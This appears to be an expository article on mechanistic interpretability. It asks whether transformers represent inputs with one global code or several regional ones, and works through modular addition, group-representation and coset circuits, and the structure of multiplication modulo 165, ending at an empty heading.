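# Stratified or localised representations in transformers: one internal code or several regional ones

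## What it means for a network to use one code or several

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer turns each piece of its input into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and computes by transforming these vectors and adding to them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study a trained network's weights and inner activity to work out what it computes, often find that a single direction in this vector space carries a meaning. For example, vectors further along the direction might represent larger numbers or truer statements. These findings usually come from inputs of one kind. The network has one code if the direction keeps its meaning for every other kind of input, and several if the meaning changes with the kind of input.

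### The parts of a one-layer transformer

Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, trained a single-layer transformer to multiply two numbers and give the remainder after division by 165. The network is small enough that all its parts can be listed. Its input is three tokens: the number a, the number b and an equals sign. (In a language model, a token is a word or a piece of one.) The network's *embedding* is a table that holds a learned vector of 128 numbers for each token. These vectors are the starting values of the *residual stream*, the running vector at each of the three positions. Every later part adds its output to this vector rather than replacing it.

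*Attention heads* carry information from one position to another. At the equals sign each head computes one weight for a and one for b, forms the weighted sum of their two vectors, multiplies it by a fixed matrix and adds the result to the stream. The weights depend on the input; the matrix does not. The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) then works on the vector at the equals sign alone. If x₁ is that vector after attention, the vector after the MLP is

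x₂ = x₁ + W_out · ReLU(W_in · x₁),

where W_in forms 512 weighted sums of the entries of x₁, ReLU replaces every negative sum by zero, and W_out turns the result back into 128 numbers. A sum that falls below zero drops out, so different inputs leave different sums in play. This, along with the changing attention weights, is how one fixed set of weights can treat two classes of input differently.

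The last part is the *unembedding*, a matrix W_U that turns the final vector x₂ into a score, or *logit*, for each possible answer. The network gives the answer with the highest logit. W_U is the same for every input, so x₂ has to be in a form that one matrix can decode, whatever codes the earlier parts use.

### Subspaces and regions

A subspace is a set of directions that form a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat sheet through the origin, while a region is a set of places. On a map, the north–south axis is a subspace and France is a region. Every town has a latitude, but only some towns are in France.

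Because every vector has a component in every subspace, one vector can hold many pieces of information at once. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) gives an example that involves no regional codes. After two attention heads have acted, the vector at one position is a sum of eight terms, four for tokens and four for their positions. The heads' matrices put these terms into subspaces from which a third head can pick out any one of them.

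Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, give the regional alternative a formula. A vector x in region k is

x = μ_k + W_k z + noise.

Here μ_k is the centre of the region, the columns of W_k are the few directions along which vectors in the region vary, and z gives how far x lies along each of them. Both μ_k and W_k depend on k, so each region has its own centre and directions. A method that looks for one set of global directions in effect assumes a single W for the whole space.

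### Four codes for eight numbers

Each number from 0 to 7 can be described by its parity (even or odd) and its size s, the number of whole twos in it. For example, 0 and 1 have size 0, and 6 and 7 have size 3. Let u, v and w be unit vectors at right angles to each other. The table gives four ways to turn the numbers into vectors.

| Code | Even number of size s | Odd number of size s | Meaning of the distance along v |
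|---|---|---|---|
| Global, without parts | 2s·v | (2s+1)·v | the number itself, for all eight |
| Factored | s·v | u + s·v | size, for all eight |
| Regional, separate subspaces | s·v | u + s·w | size for even numbers, nothing for odd ones |
| Regional, shared subspace | s·v | u + (3−s)·v | size for even numbers, 3 minus size for odd ones |

A code is *global* if a direction stands for the same thing in every input. A global code is *factored* if it is a sum of parts, each of which depends on one property of the input and lies in its own subspace. In the factored row, a change from even to odd adds the same vector u whatever the size. A code is *regional* if what a direction stands for depends on the class of the input. In the shared-subspace row, a change from even to odd at constant size adds u + (3−2s)·v, which is a different vector for each size.

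*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) shows that a factored representation takes fewer dimensions than a joint one, which encodes every combination of properties. For properties with d₁, d₂, … states, the joint form varies in (d₁ × d₂ × …) − 1 dimensions and the factored form in (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + …. If each state had its own direction, two parities and four sizes would take seven dimensions jointly and four when factored.

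Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from five hidden processes that ran in parallel. They merged the five outputs at each step into one arbitrary token, so nothing in the data marked the parts. A joint representation would vary in 242 dimensions, a factored one in 10. After training, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variance. The embedding table alone already had the factored form, with about 12 non-negligible dimensions. To find the subspaces, the team varied one process while holding the other four constant, and recorded the directions in which the vectors moved. The five sets of directions took up 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when pooled, so the subspaces were nearly perpendicular. When the team added noise that made a factored code lose information, the networks still went through a factored stage early in training and spread into more dimensions only later.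 A transformer can therefore learn a factored code without its designers encouraging it, which makes such a code a serious alternative explanation wherever someone proposes regional codes.

### Separate subspaces or a shared one

The two regional rows of the table describe different claims, so different evidence would count against each. Suppose someone learns to read size off v using only even numbers. Applied to odd numbers, this reading returns 0 every time if the subspaces are separate, but returns the sizes in reverse if the subspace is shared, so that 7 looks like the smallest odd number and 1 like the largest.

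With separate subspaces, the same person can read the size of all eight numbers, because the distance along v + w equals the size in both classes. One could even call this a global code with two properties, "size, if the number is even" and "size, if the number is odd". With the reversed code, where the classes share a subspace, no single direction gives the size of all eight numbers, whatever the offset, so a global linear reading is ruled out. Separate subspaces are therefore the weaker claim, though they look more dramatic. They become a claim about several codes only with evidence that later parts of the network treat the two subspaces differently. Chen and colleagues describe the classes in their multiplication network as sitting in localised subspaces, but also report that these subspaces overlap, so it is unclear which of the two claims they are making.

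### What clusters in a plot can show

Much of the evidence for regions begins with a plot in which the vectors are reduced to two or three dimensions, coloured by class, and seen to form separate clumps. The toy example shows that such clumps are weak evidence for regions. The factored code and the shared-subspace code place their points in the same eight spots, two parallel rows of four, so their plots are identical when coloured by parity. The gap between the rows comes from u, which encodes only "odd". The code with separate subspaces also gives two clumps.

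In Shafran and colleagues' formula, clumps are evidence that the centres μ_k differ, but the regional claim is about W_k. They point out that rotating the columns of W_k among themselves doesn't change how well the model fits, so even a good fit determines only the subspace a region occupies, not what each direction in it represents. To tell a reversed code from a factored one, a researcher has to know what the individual inputs are and compare how the same property is represented in each class.

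XLM-R, a multilingual language model trained on text in 100 languages, has both clumps and common directions. In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) fitted a flat slice of the model's space to each of 88 languages, centred on that language's average vector. They then projected one language's vectors onto a slice and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Predictions worsened only a little with the language's own slice but a great deal with another language's. In the middle layers, most of this harm disappeared when they shifted the other language's slice to pass through the first language's average. In layers six to eleven, two languages' slices differed on average by no more than a rotation of less than five degrees would produce.

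So the representations of different languages occupy different regions but vary in nearly the same directions, as we would expect from a factored code with language as one factor. The network could still use those directions differently in each language. As evidence against this, Chang and colleagues also found that the languages share axes for a token's position and its part of speech. Chen and colleagues use plots of their embeddings only as illustration and base their argument on other measurements.

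### Stratified spaces and partitions

The title of the multiplication paper calls mechanisms "stratified", a word with an exact meaning in geometry. A *manifold* is a space that looks flat from close up around every point, as the surface of the Earth does. *Scaffoldings and Spines* (Bendich, Gasparovic and colleagues, 2016) describes a *stratified space* as one that splits into manifold pieces, called strata, which may differ in dimension and which fit together in a uniform way. One example is a plane pierced by a line, like a sheet of paper with a knitting needle through it. The plane has two dimensions and the line has one, but the space around the puncture looks like neither. The strata are the paper without the puncture, the two halves of the needle, and the puncture itself.

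The definition also restricts how the pieces meet. *Stratified Space Learning* (2019) requires that the strata do not overlap, and that any stratum touching the closure of another (that other stratum together with its edge) lies wholly inside that closure. The puncture meets this condition because it belongs to the edge of the paper and of both halves of the needle. *Towards Stratification Learning through Homology Inference* (2010) uses a narrower definition, under which every piece must lie in the closure of the piece of highest dimension, and gives a plane punctured by a line as an example that this definition excludes.

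Partitioning inputs into classes requires much less structure than a stratified space. For example, sorting 0 to 7 into even and odd numbers involves no smooth pieces, dimensions or edges. The "strata" in the multiplication work are classes of this kind, each containing the numbers that have the same greatest common divisor with 165. This grouping is a fact of arithmetic and holds whatever the network does. Whether a network's vectors lie on smooth pieces that meet in a regular way is a geometric question, and researchers have tested it statistically on the token embeddings of language models.

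Li and Sarwate (2025), in *Unraveling the Localized Latents*, conjecture that the output vectors of language models form a stratified space in the geometric sense. They sorted the vectors of texts from several sources into five groups and found that the groups differed in dimension, from 2 to 16 in one small Llama model. This fits the conjecture, but they chose the number of groups beforehand, so the result does not show that the vectors naturally form five groups. They also did not examine how the groups meet. The STRAT architecture of Lopes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Logic*, is "stratified" in a third sense, because its designers split the residual stream into two perpendicular subspaces, one for values and one for types.

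### Why the answer matters for interpretability

Two of the most common tools in interpretability depend on a direction having the same meaning across inputs. A *probe* is a simple classifier, often just one direction, fitted to a network's vectors to read off a property such as whether a statement is true. *Steering* adds a direction to the residual stream to change what the network does. In the reversed toy code, a probe fitted on even numbers ranks the odd numbers backwards, and steering along v to make a number larger makes every odd number smaller.

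Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found something close to this in BERT, an early language model. They looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in several text collections. In a collection of Quora questions, these sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages they described dated events, and in novels they described people pulling documents and walkie-talkies out of bags and coats. Each collection by itself suggested a clear interpretation of the neuron. The collections also formed separate clusters in BERT's space. The team concluded that some directions have a meaning across the whole space, while others, which they called dataset-level concepts, have one only in the region a particular collection occupies.

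A more recent case concerns truth. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a direction in Google's Gemma 3 model that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They included examples in which the user had told the model to give the opposite answer to every question, so that the direction would not merely track which answer the model was about to give. They then replayed conversations in which the model claims to be conscious or discusses chakras. The direction still worked for general science questions, but it flipped for questions on the topic of the conversation, placing false answers on the "true" side. In separate tests, steering along a direction sometimes had opposite effects at different points in the same conversation.

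Whatever the cause, this is a problem for anyone who hopes to build a lie detector from such a probe. It is less clear whether it shows a regional code. The direction may have had one meaning all along, such as "what the character now speaking would hold true", which would make it a global code for a property that nobody had set out to find. Lampinen and colleagues lean towards a role-play explanation. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the probe's reading swung back and forth with the speaker.

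## How networks compute group operations with a single code

It is hard to tell whether the meaning of a "truth" direction in a language model changes, because nobody can write down exactly what it should represent. This is easier to check in arithmetic, where the task has an exact definition and researchers can compare a network's vectors with the mathematics. Chen and colleagues describe their regional mechanism as an extension of a global one that other teams had worked out in networks that add numbers or combine permutations.

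### Adding numbers on a circle

Addition modulo 113 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, the same size as the multiplication network described above, on 30% of the 113 × 113 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these, and after about 10,000 passes through the data it began to answer the other 70% correctly, a delayed jump that researchers call *grokking*. Memorised answers would not help with unseen pairs, so the weights had to contain a general method.

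The method places the numbers evenly around a circle. At *frequency* k, each step from a number to the next moves k/113 of a full turn, so the number a sits at the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113. The embedding stores the cosine and sine of this angle. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, which the network does with the identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb).

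The attention heads and the MLP compute the products on the right. To score a candidate answer c, the last matrices use one more identity:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc).

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so a matrix can compute the score as a weighted sum with fixed weights. The score is 1 if c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise.

For example, 3 + 6 equals 2 modulo 7. At frequency 1, each step is a seventh of a turn, so 3 is at about 154° and 6 is at about 309°. Their cosines are −0.90 and 0.62, and their sines are 0.43 and −0.78. The first identity gives (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) ≈ −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. These are the coordinates of the point at about 103°, which represents 2. The table gives scores for all seven candidates, using frequency 1 alone and then frequencies 1 and 2 together. At frequency 2, each step is two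 sevenths of a turn.

| Candidate c | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The right answer scores 0.38 higher than the best wrong answer with one frequency and 1.60 higher with two, because the wrong answers that score well at one frequency score badly at the other. Using more than one frequency matters more when the modulus is larger. With a modulus of 113 and one frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer.

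Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The team found these with a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly each frequency is present in a sequence of values. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the neuron's variation. The five predicted cosines explained 95% of the variation in the logits. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the logits sharply raised the network's error. When the team deleted everything except those five, the error fell by 70%, so the remainder had been noise.

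This is a global code. The direction for cos(w·a) at frequency 14 represents the same function of a for all 113 numbers. The neurons specialise by frequency, but a frequency-14 neuron takes part in the computation for every pair of inputs. The code isn't factored, however. Since 113 is prime, the position on any one of the five circles determines the number, so the five circles encode the same information rather than independent properties.

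*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews follow-up studies that named the method the *Clock* and found that other training settings could produce different mechanisms. The studies also found that one-layer networks without attention used every available frequency, while transformers used only a few. So a global code need not be sparse. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating model that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

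### A recipe for any group

The integers modulo 113 form a *group* under addition. A group is a set with an associative operation and an identity (here 0), in which every element a has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity (here 113 − a, modulo 113). The 120 permutations of five objects also form a group, where the operation is applying one permutation and then another. Unlike in addition, the order matters.

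Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a recipe that covers all finite groups and relies on *representations*. A representation ρ assigns a square matrix ρ(g) to each group element g, so that multiplying the matrices mirrors the group's operation (ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)). For addition at one frequency, ρ(a) is the 2 × 2 matrix that rotates the plane by the angle w·a. Every representation of a finite group breaks down into a few basic ones, called *irreducible* representations. For addition, these correspond to the frequencies.

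The recipe, Group Composition via Representation (GCR), has three steps:

1. The embedding turns a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The middle of the network multiplies them to get ρ(ab).
3. The unembedding gives each candidate c the score tr(ρ(ab)·ρ(c⁻¹)) = tr(ρ(abc⁻¹)).

Here tr is the *trace*, the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal, and the trace of ρ(g) is the *character* of ρ at g. For a commutative group such as addition, each matrix can be reduced to a single complex number, which is then the character. As g varies, the character forms a wave, and combining two group elements multiplies their values.

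The scoring works because the character has its highest value at the identity. A d × d matrix ρ(g) has d eigenvalues, and since some power of g is the identity, each is a complex number of absolute value 1. The trace is their sum, so it can't exceed d, and it reaches d only if ρ(g) is the identity matrix. If c = ab, then abc⁻¹ is the identity and c gets the top score. Another candidate can tie only if ρ gives the same matrix to different elements, and adding the scores from several representations can break such ties. For addition, the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the Clock's score up to a factor of two.

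**Step 3 needs an inverse for every candidate c.** The network doesn't have to calculate it, because training can store the entries of ρ(c⁻¹) in the unembedding. But c⁻¹ has to exist, and under multiplication modulo a composite number such as 165, some candidates, such as 5, have no inverse. Mathematicians have developed a representation theory for finite monoids, whose elements need not have inverses, and Chen and colleagues build on it. Chughtai and colleagues had suggested extending the work to multiplication tables without inverses, but thought that no such theory existed.

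Chughtai and colleagues tested the recipe mainly on the permutations of five objects, using a small network with 128 neurons and no attention. Two representations accounted for nearly everything the network did. The *sign* representation is a single number, +1 if a permutation consists of an even number of swaps and −1 if odd. The *standard* representation assigns each permutation a 4 × 4 matrix. Together they take 1 + 16 = 17 dimensions, and the embedding tables used only those 17 of the 120 available. Seven neurons handled the sign representation, 119 handled the standard representation, and two were always off.

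The sign neurons show how a network can multiply using only sums and ReLU. If s and t are the signs of the two permutations, then

ReLU(s+t) + ReLU(−s−t) − ReLU(s−t) − ReLU(t−s) = 2st.

For s = t = 1 the left side is 2 + 0 − 0 − 0, and for s = 1 and t = −1 it is 0 + 0 − 2 − 0. The trained network contained neurons of all four types, and its unembedding supplied the plus and minus signs.

The evidence for 4 × 4 multiplication was less direct. Only 11% of the variation in the standard neurons followed ρ(ab), while 77% followed ρ(a) or ρ(b) alone. But deleting the ρ(ab) part raised the network's loss, a measure of its error, from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.8 of random guessing. Deleting the ρ(a) and ρ(b) parts did not change the loss. The team did not work out how the ReLUs performed the larger multiplication.

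They found signs of the same recipe in seven groups and in both transformers and simpler networks, but the choice of representations differed between training runs that started from different random weights (*seeds*). *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, explains that the recipe is proved to give right answers, while the finding that trained networks use it is empirical. It adds that researchers can still find out which representations a network will learn only by looking. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) mathematically studies whether trained networks use the recipe, for arbitrary finite groups.

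### Multiplication modulo a prime

Modular multiplication at first seemed not to fit this picture. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reported that transformers trained on it use all frequencies about equally, which looks much less orderly than using only five. The paper did not attempt to write down the full algorithm.

In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (June 2026) argued that the disorder came from the analysis. The numbers 1 to 112 form a group under multiplication modulo 113, and each is a power of 3, with an exponent called its *discrete logarithm*. Multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents, so in terms of exponents the task is addition modulo 112. Zero has no inverse and so isn't in the group, and Nguyen left it out of the training data.

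One can do this by hand modulo 7. The powers of 3, starting with 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and then they repeat. To multiply 4 by 5, one writes them as 3⁴ and 3⁵. The exponents add up to 9, which is 3 modulo 6, so the product is 3³, which is 6. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, because 20 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7.

If a network stores the cosine of an angle that makes one full turn as the exponent runs from 0 to 5, the values in order of the exponents are 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, which form a smooth wave. In the usual order, for the numbers 1 to 6, the same values are 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1, which looks like noise. A classical result in number theory, on Gauss sums, shows that a pure wave in the exponents, cosine and sine together, breaks down into ordinary waves modulo a prime with every frequency except zero at equal strength. A network with a single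 multiplicative frequency would therefore produce the "all frequencies" finding.

The group structure was already known. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) had mentioned a few months earlier that multiplication modulo 113 has the same kind of Fourier decomposition as addition, and Nguyen credits Doshi and colleagues with finding discrete logarithms in weights they had derived by hand in 2024. Nguyen's contribution was to analyse a trained transformer in these coordinates. The network had the same architecture and training settings as the one for addition, and it answered all unseen pairs correctly. Nguyen measured its frequencies twice, once with the numbers in their usual order (the *additive basis*) and once in the order of their exponents (the *multiplicative basis*).

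| Measurement | Additive basis | Multiplicative basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Effective number of frequencies | 52.7 | 4.1 |
| Key frequencies | none | 2, 8, 47, 56 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 if a few account for nearly all the strength. A frequency counts as key if it is more than five times as strong as the median. When Nguyen plotted the neurons' activity with both inputs in exponent order, diagonal stripes appeared, as expected if a neuron responds to the sum of the two exponents. Nguyen concluded from this that the network runs the Clock on exponents. The network scores a candidate c by adding up cosines of w(α + β − γ), where α, β and γ are the exponents of a, b and c.

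In follow-up experiments the pattern held for ten primes between 59 and 113, with four to seven key frequencies each. For 113 it appeared in about 80% of seeds, with Gini coefficients from 0.45 to 0.61. The paper doesn't describe what the other networks did. It also reports no deletion experiments like those of Nanda and colleagues, so the evidence that the network *uses* these waves is the tuning of the neurons and the close match with addition. Still, the two columns are so far apart that I see no reason in the figures to doubt the main claim.

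**In tasks other than multiplication too, a code can look dense, and its network unprincipled, only because someone reads it in the wrong coordinates.** If no single set of waves fits a network, it may have several codes, or one code in coordinates nobody has tried. However, a researcher who was free to reorder 112 numbers at will could make almost anything look regular. Nguyen's ordering avoids this problem because it comes from the task, not from the network. The only free choice is which number to take powers of, and replacing 3 with another suitable number only relabels the frequencies.

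### Cosets or matrices

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of network as Chughtai and colleagues on permutations of five and six objects, but reached a different conclusion about how it works. They explain it using *cosets*, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup (a smaller group inside a group) divides the whole group. For example, the 120 permutations of five objects are the ways to shuffle five cards. The 24 shuffles that leave the card in position 5 where it is form a subgroup. Its cosets are five blocks of 24 shuffles, one for each position that card can end up in.

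One of their example neurons tests whether two shuffles in a row send the card in position 5 to position 1. Suppose the first shuffle sends that card to position m, and the second sends whatever card is in position m′ to position 1. The neuron receives 2(m − 3) from the first shuffle and 2(3 − m′) from the second, which add up to 2(m − m′). This sum is zero exactly when m = m′, which means the card ends up in position 1. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so a partner neuron with reversed signs responds to those. If either neuron is active, the card went elsewhere, and the unembedding lowers the logits of all 24 shuffles that send it to position 1. Together, the tests for all 25 combinations of starting and final position rule out every answer but the right one.

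Stander and colleagues examined 128 networks trained on five objects and 100 trained on six. For over 99% of the neurons, sorting the inputs by the cosets of some subgroup reduced the variation in the neuron's input, usually to almost nothing. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which lets a neuron compute 2|m − m′| on its own. Accuracy stayed at 100% and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The coset account predicts this improvement, which there is no reason to expect if the networks multiply matrices. Apart from the sign, they found no evidence of matrix multiplication in the networks.

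The logits matched the characters so well because the number of cards that the shuffles ab and c send to the same position always equals 1 plus the character of the standard representation at abc⁻¹. A network that only counts these agreements therefore produces the logits that GCR predicts, so no measurement of the logits can distinguish the two accounts.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that each team had described part of one structure. In the standard representation, every shuffle rotates or reflects a four-dimensional space so that five evenly spaced vectors are permuted, just as the symmetries of a tetrahedron permute its four corners. A neuron's input from a shuffle depends on where the shuffle sends one of these vectors, measured along a fixed axis. This measurement is a weighted sum of the entries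 of the shuffle's matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, and it takes at most five values, one for each coset, as Stander and colleagues had found.

A complete circuit has a neuron for each pair of vectors, so the standard representation, which permutes five vectors, needs 25 neurons. Wu and colleagues showed that another representation with matrices of the same size permutes at least ten vectors, so it needs at least 100. This explains why networks learn the standard representation far more often than the other one, which was a puzzle in the earlier work.

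They then checked their explanation with a proof. A program takes the trained weights and builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates the margin by which the right answer leads in the idealised network, and an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the ideal ones. Wherever the margin exceeds that limit, the real network must be right. The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half, and many of these were found to depart from the explanation in specific ways, such as lacking neurons for some of the pairs.

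A similar program based on cosets alone guaranteed 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues don't treat this as a refutation, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and theirs may have been too pessimistic. They criticise the earlier intervention experiments more sharply, because repeating them on a network that the coset account could not describe gave results in the same direction. Passing such tests is therefore weaker support than it seems.

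### Why blocks of inputs do not make a regional code

A neuron that responds to cosets can belong to a single code rather than a regional one, even though it treats some classes of inputs differently from others. The direction for "sends card 5 to position 1" has the same meaning for all 120 shuffles, much like the vector u that marked odd numbers in the factored toy code.

The blocks also overlap. Sorting the shuffles by where card 5 goes gives five blocks, and sorting them by where card 4 goes gives five others, so each shuffle belongs to one block in each sorting. The network identifies a shuffle by combining these memberships, rather than by first finding its block and then switching to a code that applies only there.

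Nguyen's multiplication network also groups numbers into blocks, although it uses plain waves. At frequency 56, each increase of 1 in the exponent is half a turn, so the wave is +1 for even exponents and −1 for odd ones. A neuron tuned to this frequency divides the 112 numbers into two cosets of 56. Frequency 8 divides them into 14 cosets of eight, and frequency 2 into 56 cosets of two. Only frequency 47 separates all the numbers. The score adds the four cosines in the same way for every input, whichever blocks it belongs to.

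For the permutation networks, Wu and colleagues' formula gives a stronger argument for a single code. In their circuit, the score of candidate z for inputs x and y depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹. Multiplying both x and z on the left by any element g leaves the score unchanged, because the g cancels. For any two blocks of the same sorting, some g carries one onto the other, so the circuit scores answers by the same rule in every block. This is why the program could check the idealised network on a single pair of inputs. The argument covers only the networks that fit the explanation, about half of those the team trained. In the others, there would be evidence of a regional code if, for example, the direction for where card 2 goes meant one thing when card 5 stays in place and another when card 5 moves. None of the three teams reports anything of that kind.

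## Why multiplication modulo a composite number divides the inputs into classes

Addition, the shuffles of five cards and multiplication modulo a prime (without zero) are all groups, so every candidate answer has an inverse. If the modulus is composite, many candidates have no inverse. Modulo 15, for example, 4 · 3 is 12, and 14 · 3 is 42, which also leaves a remainder of 12. If 3 had an inverse, multiplying 12 by it would give both 4 and 14, which is impossible. The number 12 has no inverse either, because 12 is 4 · 3, so if 12y were 1, 4y would be an inverse of 3.

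Numbers that have an inverse are called *units*, and they share no factor with the modulus other than 1. Modulo 165 there are 80 units, so only 6,400 of the 27,225 possible pairs consist of two units. Group Composition via Representation (GCR) works unchanged for these pairs, but it defines no score for a candidate without an inverse, such as 12 modulo 15. Chen and colleagues propose a substitute for the missing inverses that depends on sorting the numbers into classes.

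### Sorting numbers by their common factor with the modulus

The numbers from 0 to n − 1 form a *monoid* under multiplication modulo n. A monoid is like a group, except that its elements may lack inverses. The *gcd class* J_d contains all numbers whose greatest common divisor with n is d. Every number divides 0, so the greatest common divisor of 0 and n is n, and 0 is the only member of J_n.

| Class for n = 6 | Elements | Class for n = 15 | Elements |
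|---|---|---|---|
| J₁ | 1, 5 | J₁ | 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 11, 13, 14 |
| J₂ | 2, 4 | J₃ | 3, 6, 9, 12 |
| J₃ | 3 | J₅ | 5, 10 |
| J₆ | 0 | J₁₅ | 0 |

Multiplication modulo a composite number n sorts the inputs into classes. Two numbers belong to the same class exactly when each is a multiple of the other modulo n. Modulo 15, 3 and 12 share a class because 3 × 4 = 12 and 12 × 4 = 48, which is 3 again. The number 0 is in a different class, because 3 × 5 gives 0 but every multiple of 0 is 0.

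### Why each class is a group

Suppose n is *square-free*, which means no prime divides it twice. For example, 165 = 3 · 5 · 11 is square-free, but 12 = 2 · 2 · 3 is not. Let d be any divisor of n, and let m = n/d.

1. Since n is square-free, d and m have no prime in common. By the Chinese remainder theorem, the remainders of a number modulo d and modulo m then determine the number modulo n, and every pair of remainders occurs.
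2. A number is in J_d exactly if its remainder modulo d is 0 and its remainder modulo m is a unit modulo m.
3. If two numbers are in J_d, their product also has remainder 0 modulo d. Its remainder modulo m is a product of two units, which is a unit. So the product stays in J_d.
4. Multiplication in J_d therefore works just like multiplication of the units modulo m, which form a group. The identity of J_d is the number with remainder 0 modulo d and 1 modulo m. To invert an element, one keeps the remainder 0 and inverts the other one.

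The identity of the class is its *local identity*, and the inverse of c within the class is the *local inverse* of c, written c♯. A local identity equals its own square, so it is an *idempotent*.

Modulo 15, the elements 3, 6, 9 and 12 of J₃ have remainders 3, 1, 4 and 2 modulo 5. The local identity is 6, because its remainder is 1. For example, 6 · 12 = 72, which is 12 modulo 15. The local inverse of 12 is 3, because their remainders 2 and 3 multiply to 6, which is 1 modulo 5. Multiplying the elements themselves gives 12 · 3 = 36, which is 6 modulo 15. The class is cyclic, since the powers of 3 run through 3, 9, 12 and 6 before they repeat.

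*Idempotence in Carmichael and Giuga numbers* (2026) uses powers with the exponent φ(n), the number of units modulo n, to find local identities without solving for remainders. For n = 15 the exponent is 8. Modulo 15, 3⁸ leaves a remainder of 6 and 5⁸ a remainder of 10, which are the local identities of J₃ and J₅. These add up to 1 modulo 15, and the paper proves that the corresponding powers of d and n/d add up to 1 modulo n whenever n is square-free.

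For n = 165 there are eight classes. In the table, C₁₀ stands for addition modulo 10, and C₄ × C₁₀ for two separate additions, one modulo 4 and one modulo 10.

| Class | Elements | Local identity | Works like the units modulo | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J₁ | 80 | 1 | 165 | C₂ × C₄ × C₁₀ |
| J₃ | 40 | 111 | 55 | C₄ × C₁₀ |
| J₅ | 20 | 100 | 33 | C₂ × C₁₀ |
| J₁₁ | 8 | 121 | 15 | C₂ × C₄ |
| J₁₅ | 10 | 45 | 11 | C₁₀ |
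| J₃₃ | 4 | 66 | 5 | C₄ |
| J₅₅ | 2 | 55 | 3 | C₂ |
| J₁₆₅ | 1 | 0 | 1 | one element |

The last column extends the discrete logarithm to these classes. For instance, every element of J₃ is a power of 12 times a power of 156, so it has two exponents instead of one. The same three cyclic groups, C₂, C₄ and C₁₀, recur across the classes. They correspond to the primes 3, 5 and 11 respectively, and a class contains the group of each prime that does not divide its elements.

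For a given modulus, the same formula gives the local inverse in every class. Modulo 15, the fourth power of any number is 0 or 1 modulo 3 and also 0 or 1 modulo 5, so c⁴ is the local identity of c's class and c♯ = c³. Modulo 165, the formula is c♯ = c¹⁹. *Factoring the Dedekind-Frobenius determinant of a semigroup* (Steinberg, 2021) defines an *inverse semigroup* as one in which every element s has a unique partner s* with ss*s = s and s*ss* = s*. (A semigroup is a monoid that may lack an identity.) The numbers modulo a square-free number form an inverse semigroup under multiplication, and the partner of c is c♯.

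### Products that leave their class

If a is in J_d and b is in J_e, then ab is in the class of lcm(d, e), the least common multiple of d and e. A prime factor of n divides ab exactly when it divides a or b, so the primes that ab shares with n are those that divide d or e. When n is square-free, the product of these primes is lcm(d, e). Modulo 165, for example, 12 is in J₃ and 10 is in J₅, and their product 120 is in J₁₅, while 33 · 55 is 0 because lcm(33, 55) is 165.

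Multiplication can add primes to this list but never remove them. A unit times an element of J₃ stays in J₃, and any multiple of an element of J₁₅ is either in J₁₅ or 0. As a result, some answers are much more common than others. Of the 27,225 pairs modulo 165, 945 have the product 0, while each unit is the product of only 80.

### The proposed scoring rule

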